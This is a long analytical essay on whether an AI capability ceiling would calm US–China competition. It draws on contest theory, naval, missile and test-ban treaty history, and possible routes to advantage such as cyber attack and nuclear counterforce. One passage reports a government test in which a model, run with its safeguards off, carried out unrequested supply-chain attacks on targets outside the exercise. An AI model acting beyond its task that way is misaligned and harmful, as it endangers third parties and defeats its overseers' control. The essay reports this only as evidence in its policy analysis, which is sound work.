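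Negotiators would have to set a ceiling long before they knew how much each country would want the prize in later years, which makes a rise in spending less likely on average. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* acknowledges that a lower cap can raise spending when the contestants value the prize in certain ways, but finds that if those values are not yet known, a lower cap always reduces expected spending. A treaty would probably last through many changes in what each government wanted, so this average may be a better guide than any single example.

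The result also depends on Che and Gale's assumption that two contestants who bid the same amount have equal chances, which is why the cap helps the weaker one. In *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (2006), the politician already prefers one lobbyist's position, and the cap always helps that lobbyist. Once the cap is low enough to matter, lowering it further always cuts expected spending. Two countries stopped at the same AI ceiling would not be equal either. If the United States had more chips, richer companies or stronger allies, a tie in AI capability might still leave it ahead, and China would have less reason to spend more.

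Einy, Haimanko and colleagues, in *Common-value All-pay Auctions with Asymmetric Information and Bid Caps*, studied contests in which the prize is worth the same to both contestants but one knows more about its value. They found that even with this unequal knowledge, some caps raise total effort, while a fairly high cap leaves it unchanged.

Laboratory evidence gives the theory moderate support. In *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants*, Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2022) ran all-pay auctions with unequal players. Bid caps made the weaker players much less likely to give up and could also raise total spending. Players did not always bid as the theory predicted. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues attribute this mostly to people thinking only a few steps ahead about what others would do. Such experiments involve strangers and small sums, so they are better evidence for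 the mechanism than for how governments behave.

### Why level rivals try hardest

An all-pay auction is over in one round, but countries develop AI over years and can see roughly how far ahead or behind they are. Models of research races include both features. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) finds that the winner of a two-player race often behaves as if it were alone, with any effect of the competition ending after the first stage. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* explains that a follower should drop out if the leader can be sure of staying ahead until the end. Even a follower that is almost level will give up unless it has some way to jump in front.

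The follower stays in the race for longer when chance affects progress. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987) similarly found that, in a two-stage patent race, both firms work harder if the follower catches up. In *Racing Under Uncertainty*, a later model with players of unequal ability, a player that falls behind still becomes discouraged.

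A ceiling would change this pattern by making the leader wait. A follower that might otherwise have given up would know it could catch up eventually, and sooner if knowledge flows to it from the leader. The two countries could then spend years level with each other just below the ceiling, where these models predict the most intense competition.

Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, explain why level rivals try so hard. Two firms compete in each industry of their model, and a firm that has fallen behind must catch up before it can take the lead. Each firm bases its research effort on how much more it would earn by moving one step. Competition keeps profits low when the firms are level, so either can gain a lot by pulling ahead. Both are also trying to advance the frontier at that point, whereas only the leader does so when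 one firm is ahead.

In the simplest version, a firm that is one step ahead can do no more research. The effort of each level firm, *x*₀, then solves

*x*₀²/2 + (*r* + *h*)*x*₀ = Γ/β,

where Γ is the extra profit from taking the lead, β is the cost of research, *r* is the interest rate and *h* is the rate at which a follower catches up by imitation alone. Easier imitation makes a lead less valuable, so each level firm tries less. But it also means that firms are level more often.

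The net effect can be large enough to matter. In an invented example, a leader earns 1 a year, level firms earn 0.2 each, a follower earns nothing, β is 1 and interest is 5 per cent. If imitation alone would close a gap in a year on average, the industry advances about a quarter faster than with no imitation. If imitation would close it in four months, the industry advances about a tenth more slowly than with no imitation, because leads no longer last long enough to be worth winning. Aghion and colleagues found the same rise and fall across most of their cases.

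Their results do not mean that two countries would race hardest at a ceiling they both expected to hold. Level firms try hard because the next step is profitable, but the next step past such a ceiling would be illegal and bring no gain. Γ would therefore be close to zero for AI capability itself, though still positive for things like robots or wider adoption. If both countries suspected that the ceiling would fail, Γ would include some chance of superintelligence, and being level would make the competition fiercer.

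Experiments only partly confirm that rivals try hardest when they are level. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, paired participants at random and found that average effort was highest when the two were tied. An earlier test of Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, gave this weaker support. Tied players invested more near the end, but perhaps only because players in any position invested more as they progressed. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were slightly behind, and most of the model's other predictions about the gap between players also failed.

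### Calm at first, then a sprint

Each country could learn from inspections how close the other was to superintelligence. The economist Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this knowledge would calm a race in its early years but could cause a sprint at the end. The argument is based on a model in which two rivals decide whether to deploy an AI that might destroy them both.

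The prize is worth *V*, the probability that the AI is safe is π, a disaster costs each side *D*, and deployment costs *I*. If the winner takes everything, the two sides can expect:

- the one that deploys first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- the one that comes second: −(1 − π)*D*

The danger appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π, however terrible the disaster would be. But deploying is better than having no AI at all only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where each side deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than with no AI.

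Suppose π is 0.8, *D* is 200 and *I* is 10. A country would rather deploy first than second once the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only above 62.5. With a prize of 40, the first to deploy expects to lose 18 and the second expects to lose 40. Doubling *D* raises the higher threshold to 112.5 and leaves the lower one at 12.5, so the suicide region between them grows.

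Mutual suspicion makes this worse. If a country thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.8 but its rival's only with probability 0.7, going first also appears to reduce the risk of disaster. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium", and with these numbers it is worth 20, twice the cost of deploying. The country would then rush to deploy even if the prize were worthless. An accident that convinced both sides a disaster would be worse than they had thought could therefore lead them to deploy sooner.

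The model assumes that the rival will deploy if the first country doesn't. Tan acknowledges this and contrasts his model with the work of the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who let countries choose whether to start racing. If one country's restraint might mean that nobody deploys, the danger no longer cancels out when that country compares deploying with holding back. Tan applies this reasoning to nuclear weapons, where a country that holds back can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

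A ban would try to move AI from the first situation to the second. Suppose that, if a country holds back, there is a probability *q* that its rival deploys anyway. Extending Tan's formula, the country prefers to sprint when

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*)/π.

With the same numbers, the threshold is 62.5 if the country is certain that its rival will hold back, 37.5 if it thinks the chances are even and 12.5 if it is certain that its rival will deploy. For a prize of 40, the country sprints once *q* is more than 45 per cent. This assumes that sprinting gets a country there first, which makes sprinting look better than it is.

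Tan argues that inspections would change these expectations. As long as reliable monitoring confirms that a rival could not deploy for a long time, a country has no need to hurry and can put safety first. When monitoring shows that the rival is close, a country that is behind may deploy an unsafe system early rather than lose everything. Inspections would therefore replace continuous racing with a stable period followed by a sprint. Tan thinks inspections should come with an agreement to share the prize, which would make losing less frightening.

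He argues this in words and does not derive it from the equations, which compare payoffs only at the moment of deployment and omit what each side knows about the other. The equations also assume that both sides face the same costs and learn about safety at the same rate. Still, the argument fits a capability ceiling well. Inspectors can keep confirming that nobody is close if the line is far below superintelligence, but if it is only one step below, both countries could remain for years in the position that Tan expects to end in a sprint.

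### How far the models apply to an AI ceiling

Che and Gale's contestants compete for a prize of fixed value, but a ban is meant to shrink the prize as well as limit the competition. In the earlier Tullock example, a ban that both countries trusted removed four-fifths of the prize. The same reduction would cut the values of Che and Gale's contestants from 10 and 6 to 2 and 1.2. Their total spending without a cap would fall from 4.8 to 0.96, and even the worst possible cap would raise it to no more than 1.2. The risk that a cap raises spending becomes a serious concern only if the countries doubt the ban and still think they are competing for superintelligence.

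The auction also always has a winner, but nobody wins superintelligence by reaching the limit. Two countries at the limit are tied, and the tie may last for decades. Getting there gives them AI that is useful in itself and a better starting position if the agreement collapses. A government that cared only about the useful AI would stop spending on capability once the next improvement cost more than it was worth, and might never reach the limit.

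The most important difference is that Che and Gale cap spending, while a ban on superintelligence would cap what an AI can do. A country at the ceiling can keep spending on chips, data centres and researchers, and some of that money would shorten a later sprint. Kaplan and Wettstein's model, in which rivals combine money with other kinds of effort, is closer to this situation. In that model, limiting only one of these changes the form of the costs but not their total, provided both sides can switch equally well.

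The proposals differ in how much switching they would allow. MIRI's controls on chips and research would block many ways to prepare for a sprint. Plan A, with its growing stock of chips, leaves more room for countries to keep spending at the ceiling and gives each more reason to worry about what the other is buying.

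## Where competition went under naval, missile and nuclear-test limits

If a ceiling stopped the United States and China from building more capable AI, each could put the money into whatever the agreement still allowed. Governments have accepted limits on weapons before. Five naval powers capped their battleships in 1922, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their missile launchers in 1972, and from 1958 the nuclear powers agreed several times to stop or shrink their test explosions. In every case some of the competition moved to what was still legal, though how much moved and how much harm it did varied a good deal.

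### The 10,000-ton cruiser

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan all planned larger battle fleets, but Britain could hardly afford to keep up. Its economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921, and its leaders feared that without an agreement they would fall behind the Americans or face "overwhelming expenditure", according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

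The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 stopped this race. The treaty text in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches.

Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) puts the capital ships given up at 771,000 tons for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan, nearly 1.8 million tons in all. The real saving was smaller, because many of these ships were old and the navies would soon have retired them anyway.

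The negotiators could not agree on how many cruisers each navy should have. Cruisers were smaller, faster warships that protected or raided merchant shipping, and Britain wanted the most because of its empire. The treaty therefore limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many a navy could build.

Navies soon treated the treaty maximum as the standard. U.S. Naval Institute (1931) described the 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns as "a type no navy could subsequently afford to be without". It argued that the war had given European navies no reason to want such a ship, which was too slow to catch the lighter cruisers it was meant to hunt and too weak to survive against battleships. Navies built it because it was the most powerful cruiser the treaty allowed and because their rivals had it. Britain's choices fit this account. By July 1930 it had 15 cruisers with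 8-inch guns but had laid down no light cruisers since 1918, according to figures given to Parliament (Hansard, 1930).

This is close to the prediction of Che and Gale's auction model, in which every contestant bids the cap. The new type also raised costs elsewhere. The U.S. Naval Institute article predicted that aircraft carriers would need heavier guns to fight off the new cruisers and that destroyers would have to grow, so the limit would "increase naval expenditure all along the line". Its author plainly disliked the design, though, and wrote that the race before 1922 had been "making a joke of national budgets". The article shows that the limit created a new kind of spending, but not that navies spent more in total than they would have without a treaty.

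Britain, the United States and Japan seem to have spent less on heavy cruisers than they saved by giving up capital ships. When they agreed limits on these cruisers in 1930, their combined allowance was 435,200 tons, about a quarter of the capital-ship tonnage they had given up. Tonnage is a crude measure of cost, but the gap is wide.

France and Japan were the quickest to make up for having fewer battleships by building cruisers and submarines, whose numbers were not limited, according to Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*. The United States, the richest power, held back. In a retrospective for the U.S. Naval Institute, the historian Roger Dingman recounts that Congress authorised eight large cruisers in the 1920s but at first paid for only two. A 1925 newspaper article, preserved in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, listed 40 modern cruisers for Britain, 19 for Japan and 9 for the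 United States, and predicted a new race within a year or so.

### How the 1930 treaty closed one gap and opened another

Competition in cruisers damaged relations between countries that had no other serious quarrel. In 1927 the three main naval powers met in Geneva to extend the limits to smaller ships. They failed, mostly because Britain and the United States could not agree on the size, guns and number of cruisers. Hall (1982) found that Anglo-American relations reached their lowest point after that conference.

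They succeeded in London three years later. The treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, allowed 18 heavy cruisers for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan, and capped the total tonnage of light cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that the Americans had come to the conference with a programme of 23 heavy cruisers and would now finish no more than 15 before 1936 (Hansard). Britain dropped three that it had planned, and Japan stopped at the 12 it had.

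The London treaty defined a heavy cruiser as one with any gun wider than 6.1 inches. American, Japanese and British designers responded with "light" cruisers of about the same size and fighting power as heavy ones, according to a history from the IET, a British engineering institution. Japan designed its Mogami class to comply with the treaty but allow a later refit with 8-inch guns, which would break the limit. It began replacing the guns in 1939, after the limits had lapsed. The United States designed its Brooklyn class in response to the Mogamis. *Treaty Cruiser* counts 18 heavy and nine light cruisers that the United States built under the two treaties, so the country eventually used its whole heavy allowance.

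The system ended because of the ratios, which had become a measure of national status. Many Japanese admirals thought their navy needed 70 per cent of American strength, and resented having accepted 60 per cent in battleships. After Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi forced the London treaty through, he was shot and later died of his wounds. The treaty's opponents gradually stripped its supporters of influence in the navy. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the system, demanded equal limits for the three largest navies, and walked out of the next conference in January 1936. The United States, France and Britain signed a successor treaty without Japan (NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*).

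People have long argued over whether the naval treaties made the Pacific war more likely. The strongest criticism is of a clause that barred Britain, the United States and Japan from fortifying most of their Pacific islands. Krepon quotes the historian Arthur Tiedemann, who judged that it gave Japan "unchallengeable control in East Asian waters". Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote the US Navy's wartime history, blamed the treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless. The limits on ships are harder to blame, because the United States did not build up to them. As late as 1936, its plans would not have brought the fleet to the permitted strength until 1942. Henry Stimson, who negotiated the London treaty as Secretary of State, blamed Congress and the president for the shortage of ships.

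Dingman reports that historians now generally agree that the limits improved relations and cut defence spending but did not end rivalry among naval officers. He also thinks the limits worked only while international conditions were favourable. The war followed the collapse of the limits and Japan's invasion of China, so competition in cruisers seems to have been at most a small part of its cause.

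### Missile launchers and the warheads on top of them

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against missiles. The five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines, at about 1,710 for the United States and about 2,360 for the Soviet Union. It did not limit bombers or the number of warheads each missile carried.

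American engineers had already learned to put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target, which is called MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). The United States tested it in 1968 and deployed it in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. By official American estimates, the United States had about 5,700 strategic warheads in 1972 and the Soviet Union about 2,500. By 1979 the figures were about 9,200 and 5,000, although the number of launchers had hardly changed.

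It is hard to say that the freeze caused this build-up, because the United States had developed MIRV in the 1960s, largely to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and was installing it two years before the agreement. The negotiators could have banned MIRV but did not. In 1970 Washington proposed a ban with on-site inspections, which it could expect Moscow to refuse, and Moscow proposed a ban on production that still allowed testing. The United States was ahead and had little wish to stop. Henry Kissinger, who ran the talks for President Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

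The freeze probably added to the competition. It left the Soviet Union with more launchers, and American officials defended the agreement by pointing to their lead in warheads, which made that lead harder to bargain away. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird tied his support to money for new weapons, including a long-range cruise missile that the agreement did not cover. The agreement also barred either side from converting silos for light missiles to hold heavy ones, but the two governments never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The Soviet Union then replaced many of its older light missiles with the much larger SS-19, which carried six warheads.

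The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is evidence that competition does not always move elsewhere. It allowed each side two defended sites, which a 1974 protocol cut to one, and the United States shut its only site in 1976. Both countries avoided an expensive contest between missiles and defences. The treaty also removed the main original reason for MIRV, but neither side gave up its MIRVs as a result.

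MIRVs made the balance less stable in one respect. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would need 2,000 missiles, twice as many as it has. With three per missile, it would need only 667 and could keep 333 in reserve. This gives each side more reason to strike first in a crisis rather than wait. Missiles on submarines at sea would have survived such an attack, so neither government could have expected to escape retaliation, and no war came. Still, of the three agreements, SALT I is the clearest case of competition moving somewhere more dangerous than what the agreement froze.

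### The rush before a test ban, and the crowd below a threshold

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open. The United States then carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the seven weeks before the deadline. The Soviet Union, which had announced its own halt in March, resumed testing at the end of September and carried out its last two tests in early November. The table gives the yearly counts.

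| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |

Both countries more than doubled their tests in the year the moratorium began. Part of the increase came from a large Pacific series that the Americans had planned before Eisenhower's offer, rather than from a rush to test before the moratorium. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium on 1 September 1961 and carried out nearly 60 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, of about 50 megatons. It must have prepared many of these tests while still observing the moratorium. The United States had prepared less and did not begin a comparable series until the following spring.

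The moratorium stopped American and Soviet nuclear testing, and the fallout from it, for almost three years, but the two countries then made up much of the lost ground within sixteen months. Testing resumed weeks after the Berlin Wall went up, and the surge added to the alarm, though there is little sign that the testing itself made war more likely.

A partial ban in 1963 had a more lasting effect. It forbade tests in the air, in space and under water, and the signatories moved their testing underground, where about three-quarters of all nuclear tests have taken place. The arms race hardly slowed, but the treaty largely ended the fallout from American, Soviet and British tests, which had been the public's main complaint.

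In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was to apply from the end of March 1976, and both countries used the 21 months in between to conduct tests far above it. Afterwards the largest Soviet tests clustered near 150 kilotons, and a long dispute began over whether some had exceeded the limit.

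The quarrel was about how to measure the size of an explosion. Seismologists estimate it from the magnitude of the shock sent through the ground, which rises by about 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield. American analysts had calibrated their methods in Nevada, but the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries the shock more efficiently. If this adds 0.35 to the magnitude, an explosion looks about 2.9 times as large as it was (10^(0.35/0.75)), so a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440.

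In 1984 the Reagan administration accused Moscow of "likely" violations of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Many seismologists disagreed, and in 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found the evidence consistent with Soviet compliance. That year each country let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The treaty came into force in December 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed.

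The threshold changed the tests more than the weapons. The United States later deployed a submarine warhead, the W88, with a yield of about 475 kilotons, having tested the design only below the limit. Agreeing on a number did not prevent a decade of suspicion, because the parties tested so close to it that ordinary measurement error could make a compliant test look like a violation.

### What a ceiling on AI would leave free

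Under a ceiling on AI capability, countries could still compete in at least four ways: accumulating chips, running more copies of the permitted systems, building robots, and integrating AI into their armed forces. The United States and China have different strengths in these areas.

The United States leads in chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay from late 2025, puts American computing power for AI at about ten times China's and says China has no equivalent to the hundreds of billions of dollars American companies spend on data centres. The essay cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without chip smuggling, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. Allowing the chip sales then under discussion would cut the ratio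 to about 2. Chinese firms have ordered few of the chips licensed since then, so the gap is probably still wide. The essay also reports that China expects to need about ten years to catch up in making chips.

Chips would serve the same purpose as hidden preparations did during the nuclear test moratorium. Unless an agreement restricted chips, as only the MIRI draft would, a country's stock would help determine how fast it could advance if the ceiling on AI capability failed. Japan's Mogami cruisers are a naval parallel because they were legal ships with most of the capability that treaty limits prohibited.

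Running more copies of an AI system would resemble putting multiple warheads on each missile (MIRV). The ceiling would limit what a single system could do but not how many copies a country ran, much as SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads. If two countries had equally capable AI and equally efficient software, the one with ten times the computing power could run about ten times as many copies. The United States would begin with that lead, as it did in warheads, and China would have a strong reason to close it. Spending on this competition would go mostly to electricity and chips. Outsiders would find the competition very hard to see, because neither country publishes how it divides its computing power between training models and running them.

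China's strength is in machines. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 industrial robots installed in China in 2024, more than half the world total, compared with about 34,000 in the United States. The essay describes a Chinese strategy of accepting somewhat weaker models and building them into factories, drones and humanoid robots faster than America can. It relies mostly on private conversations, so it is better evidence of what American observers think than of what Beijing has decided. Still, China's position resembles that of France and Japan in the 1920s, which were weaker in the capped class of ship and turned to the classes without limits. A ceiling would help such a strategy by stopping the American lead in models from growing.

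Military integration is the hardest of the four to measure. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, but China publishes no comparable figure. The best parallel is the U.S. Navy under the naval treaties, when it could neither build more battleships nor fortify bases in the western Pacific. American admirals redesigned their carriers and submarines and worked out how to fight across an ocean without those bases, and Dingman thinks this left them better prepared for the war than their rivals. The Washington treaty also helped by letting navies convert unfinished capital ships into carriers, which a U.S. Navy history calls "perhaps" an unintended consequence. An army limited to the same AI as its rival would likewise gain most from using it better.

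These outlets differ in how much they would help a country cross the ceiling. A treaty cruiser could not become a battleship, so spending on cruisers did not bring the banned ships much closer. Similarly, robots might frighten a rival, and whether they could win a war is disputed, but they would not do much to help anyone build superintelligence. More chips would directly shorten a sprint to superintelligence, and so would thousands of copies of a system that could do AI research. A ceiling that left those two unrestricted would encourage both countries to spend on things that make it easier to cross.

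## Whether AI below the ceiling could still give a decisive advantage

The argument that a ban would calm the race assumes that neither country could overpower the other with AI the ban permits. If one could, both would still compete for that advantage by adding chips, factories and copies of their AI systems.

Whether AI below the ceiling could still give a decisive advantage depends heavily on how high the ceiling is. Under the MIRI draft, the strongest legal systems would be roughly those that existed when the agreement began. Plan A would let both countries run AI at the level of the best human experts for years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, imagines "millions to billions" of such systems. White House economists wrote in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI able to do every human task at computer speed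 would already be superintelligent. Plan A would permit something close to that, so anyone who agrees with the economists should expect its ceiling to leave more of the advantage of superintelligence available than the MIRI draft's would.

### What it takes to overpower a nuclear-armed country

A lead over the United States or China is decisive only if it overcomes that country's nuclear weapons. Either country could lose every conventional battle and still destroy the winner's cities if enough of its nuclear weapons survived. This ability to retaliate after an attack is called a secure second strike.

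In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger one. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet Fearon sees no sign that military superiority has given the United States the power to stop North Korea's weapons programme.

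Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, made a similar point about Russia on the podcast 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but Washington has limited influence over Moscow on matters Moscow considers vital.

Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways an attacker could prevent a second strike: destroy the rival's whole arsenal at once, cut its leaders off from their forces, or build defences that stop the surviving missiles. The attacker could combine these methods, but together they would have to work almost perfectly, and nobody could rehearse the attack.

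Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker must destroy 100 submarines, silos and mobile launchers and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, it destroys them all only 37 per cent of the time. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.99 per cent chance with each. Winter-Levy says a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If one such submarine escaped and defences stopped 95 per cent of its warheads, ten would still arrive.

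An attacker might settle for less certainty if its leaders were reckless or thought war was coming anyway. But *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence ministry's research institute (NIDS), describes optimists about deterrence who think even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. China is also expanding its arsenal, so an attacker would have more to destroy. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (2023), Lieber and Press expected China's deliverable warheads to grow from about 350 to 700 within a few years, and they cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035.

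### Running many copies of a legal system

A country with more chips than its rival could run more copies of the permitted AI. The copies could design weapons, study satellite images and plan operations around the clock, and the country might turn their work into military strength before the rival could respond.

The best evidence for this route is that much of the cost of modern weapons already goes to intellectual work. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, examined the accounts of two American rocket companies. Research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. Pimpale expects AI to do most of this work and predicts it could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce by the mid-2030s.

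The accounts alone support a smaller saving. If AI did all the research and office work for nothing, total costs would fall by about 50 to 70 per cent. To reach a tenth of today's cost, the companies would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale does expect production to get cheaper, partly because components cost so much to design and test. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

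Running more copies of an AI would not remove the time needed to build and test a weapon. Suppose a ten-year programme spends four years on design and six on building, testing and training. Even if AI made design instant, the programme would still take six years, and a rival running a tenth as many copies might save nearly as much time.

Fearon expects delays for organisational reasons too. Turning a brilliant plan for a drone swarm into a force takes thousands of decisions by factory managers, suppliers and officers, who want different things and do not share everything they know. A country could avoid some of these delays by letting machines run the factories and make the decisions, but it would then depend on systems it might not fully understand or control.

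Copies assigned to AI research would be far more dangerous because they could take a country across the ceiling, but that would be breakout rather than an advantage won below the ceiling.

### Growing faster than the rival

*Introducing Plan A* gives an example of how a legal economic lead could become overwhelming. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, after ten years the American economy would be nine times the size of China's, and America "could easily crush its rival". The arithmetic is right if the two economies start equal. Each year the American economy multiplies by 2.5 and the Chinese one by 2, so the ratio between them grows by a quarter, reaching about 9.3 (1.25¹⁰) after ten years.

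The gap is much smaller at ordinary rates of growth, even when the leader still grows half as fast again as the follower.

| Leader's yearly growth | Follower's yearly growth | Leader's size relative to follower after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 15% | 10% | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 30% | 20% | 1.49 | 2.23 |
| 150% | 100% | 3.05 | 9.31 |

This route therefore requires growth that is both explosive and unequal. No large economy has ever doubled in size every year, and ten such years would make China's economy about a thousand times larger. Some economists take the possibility seriously. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* cites the economist Robin Hanson's view that AI able to do all human tasks would bring "absolutely explosive growth", but leaves that case out of its analysis. The White House paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*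 (2026) predicts a new wave of American growth after 25 years in which many poorer countries had been catching up with rich ones.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, Davidson (2025) explored how the leader in AI might end up with more than 99 per cent of world output. At constant growth rates of 150 per cent a year for the leader and 100 per cent for its rival, the leader would need about 21 years to reach 99 per cent of the two countries' combined output. Its share would rise faster if growth accelerated. Suppose two countries follow the same path, with growth of 10 per cent in one year, then 20, 40, 80 and 160 per cent. If one is a year ahead, its economy is 10 per cent larger at first and 160 per cent larger four years later.

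Forethought published Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* as speculative. Davidson deliberately set aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader from pulling away. One reader commented that they thought even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, in an intelligence explosion, but only if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. A ban that worked would prevent the intelligence explosion and with it most of that head start.

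A larger economy also doesn't give a country the power that military victory would. A ninefold lead would still be smaller than America's present lead over Russia, which has not let Washington dictate to Moscow. Growth could do the rival more harm by paying for thousands of satellites, interceptors and missiles that it could not afford to match. That would depend on the same chain of steps as an attack on the rival's nuclear forces.

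To address unequal growth, Plan A would have countries confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties could monitor, much as they would monitor data centres. Its designers evidently do not expect a capability ceiling to keep the peace by itself. Without such zones, a ceiling could also favour China, whose lead in industrial robots might let it turn AI into factory output faster.

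### Breaking into the rival's networks

Cyber attack has the strongest direct evidence, because systems that might carry it out already exist. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber capability in February 2026. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside the exercise. Such attacks reach their victims by tampering with software they trust. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

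These results show how quickly the ability is growing. They are weaker evidence of whether AI could defeat a military network, because the tests were simulations and the score depends on both how often the model attempted an attack and how often it could succeed. The released version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, but a government could probably obtain a version that does not. Even a ceiling as low as the MIRI draft's would leave this capability in use.

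A country relying on cyber attack would find flaws in its rival's networks, get inside them before a crisis and then disable the communications and sensors the rival's forces needed. To win outright, it would have to disable the system the rival's leaders use to order a nuclear launch. Fearon notes that governments already isolate such systems from other networks to a significant degree and could isolate them further. They could protect the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes.

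Even a successful attack on communications would probably disrupt them only temporarily. The attacker would have to destroy the rival's weapons or overthrow its government before the rival repaired its communications. Pimpale is much more worried than Fearon about AI's effect on nuclear deterrence, but he also thinks outright hacking of warning systems is unlikely. He does expect that AI could find flaws that would let an attacker confuse or delay a warning.

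Defenders can use AI to find and repair the same flaws. If both countries were at the same ceiling, their tools would be equally capable, and the outcome would depend on whether AI helped attack or defence more, which is unknown. Fearon adds that a country unsure whether its own systems were free of intruders might be less willing to start a complicated operation, which could be a mild force for peace. He is more concerned about a one-sided advantage. A country that could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling the enemy's networks could gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least for a time.

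### Finding and destroying nuclear forces

Countries protect nuclear weapons by putting them in hardened silos or hiding them on submarines and trucks. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argued that technology was undermining both methods because missiles were becoming more accurate and sensors were getting better at finding hidden targets. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas replied in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for this claim in the case of American missile submarines.

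Pimpale revives the argument with AI. On this account, disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but too expensive. If AI made the equipment cheap enough, a country could afford to build all of the following:

- radar satellites that could spot the wake of a moving submarine and follow mobile launchers on land, along with laser satellites that could detect submarines to a depth of 200 metres in clear weather;
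- underwater drones to follow each submarine once the satellites had found it;
- tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to shoot down any missiles that survived.

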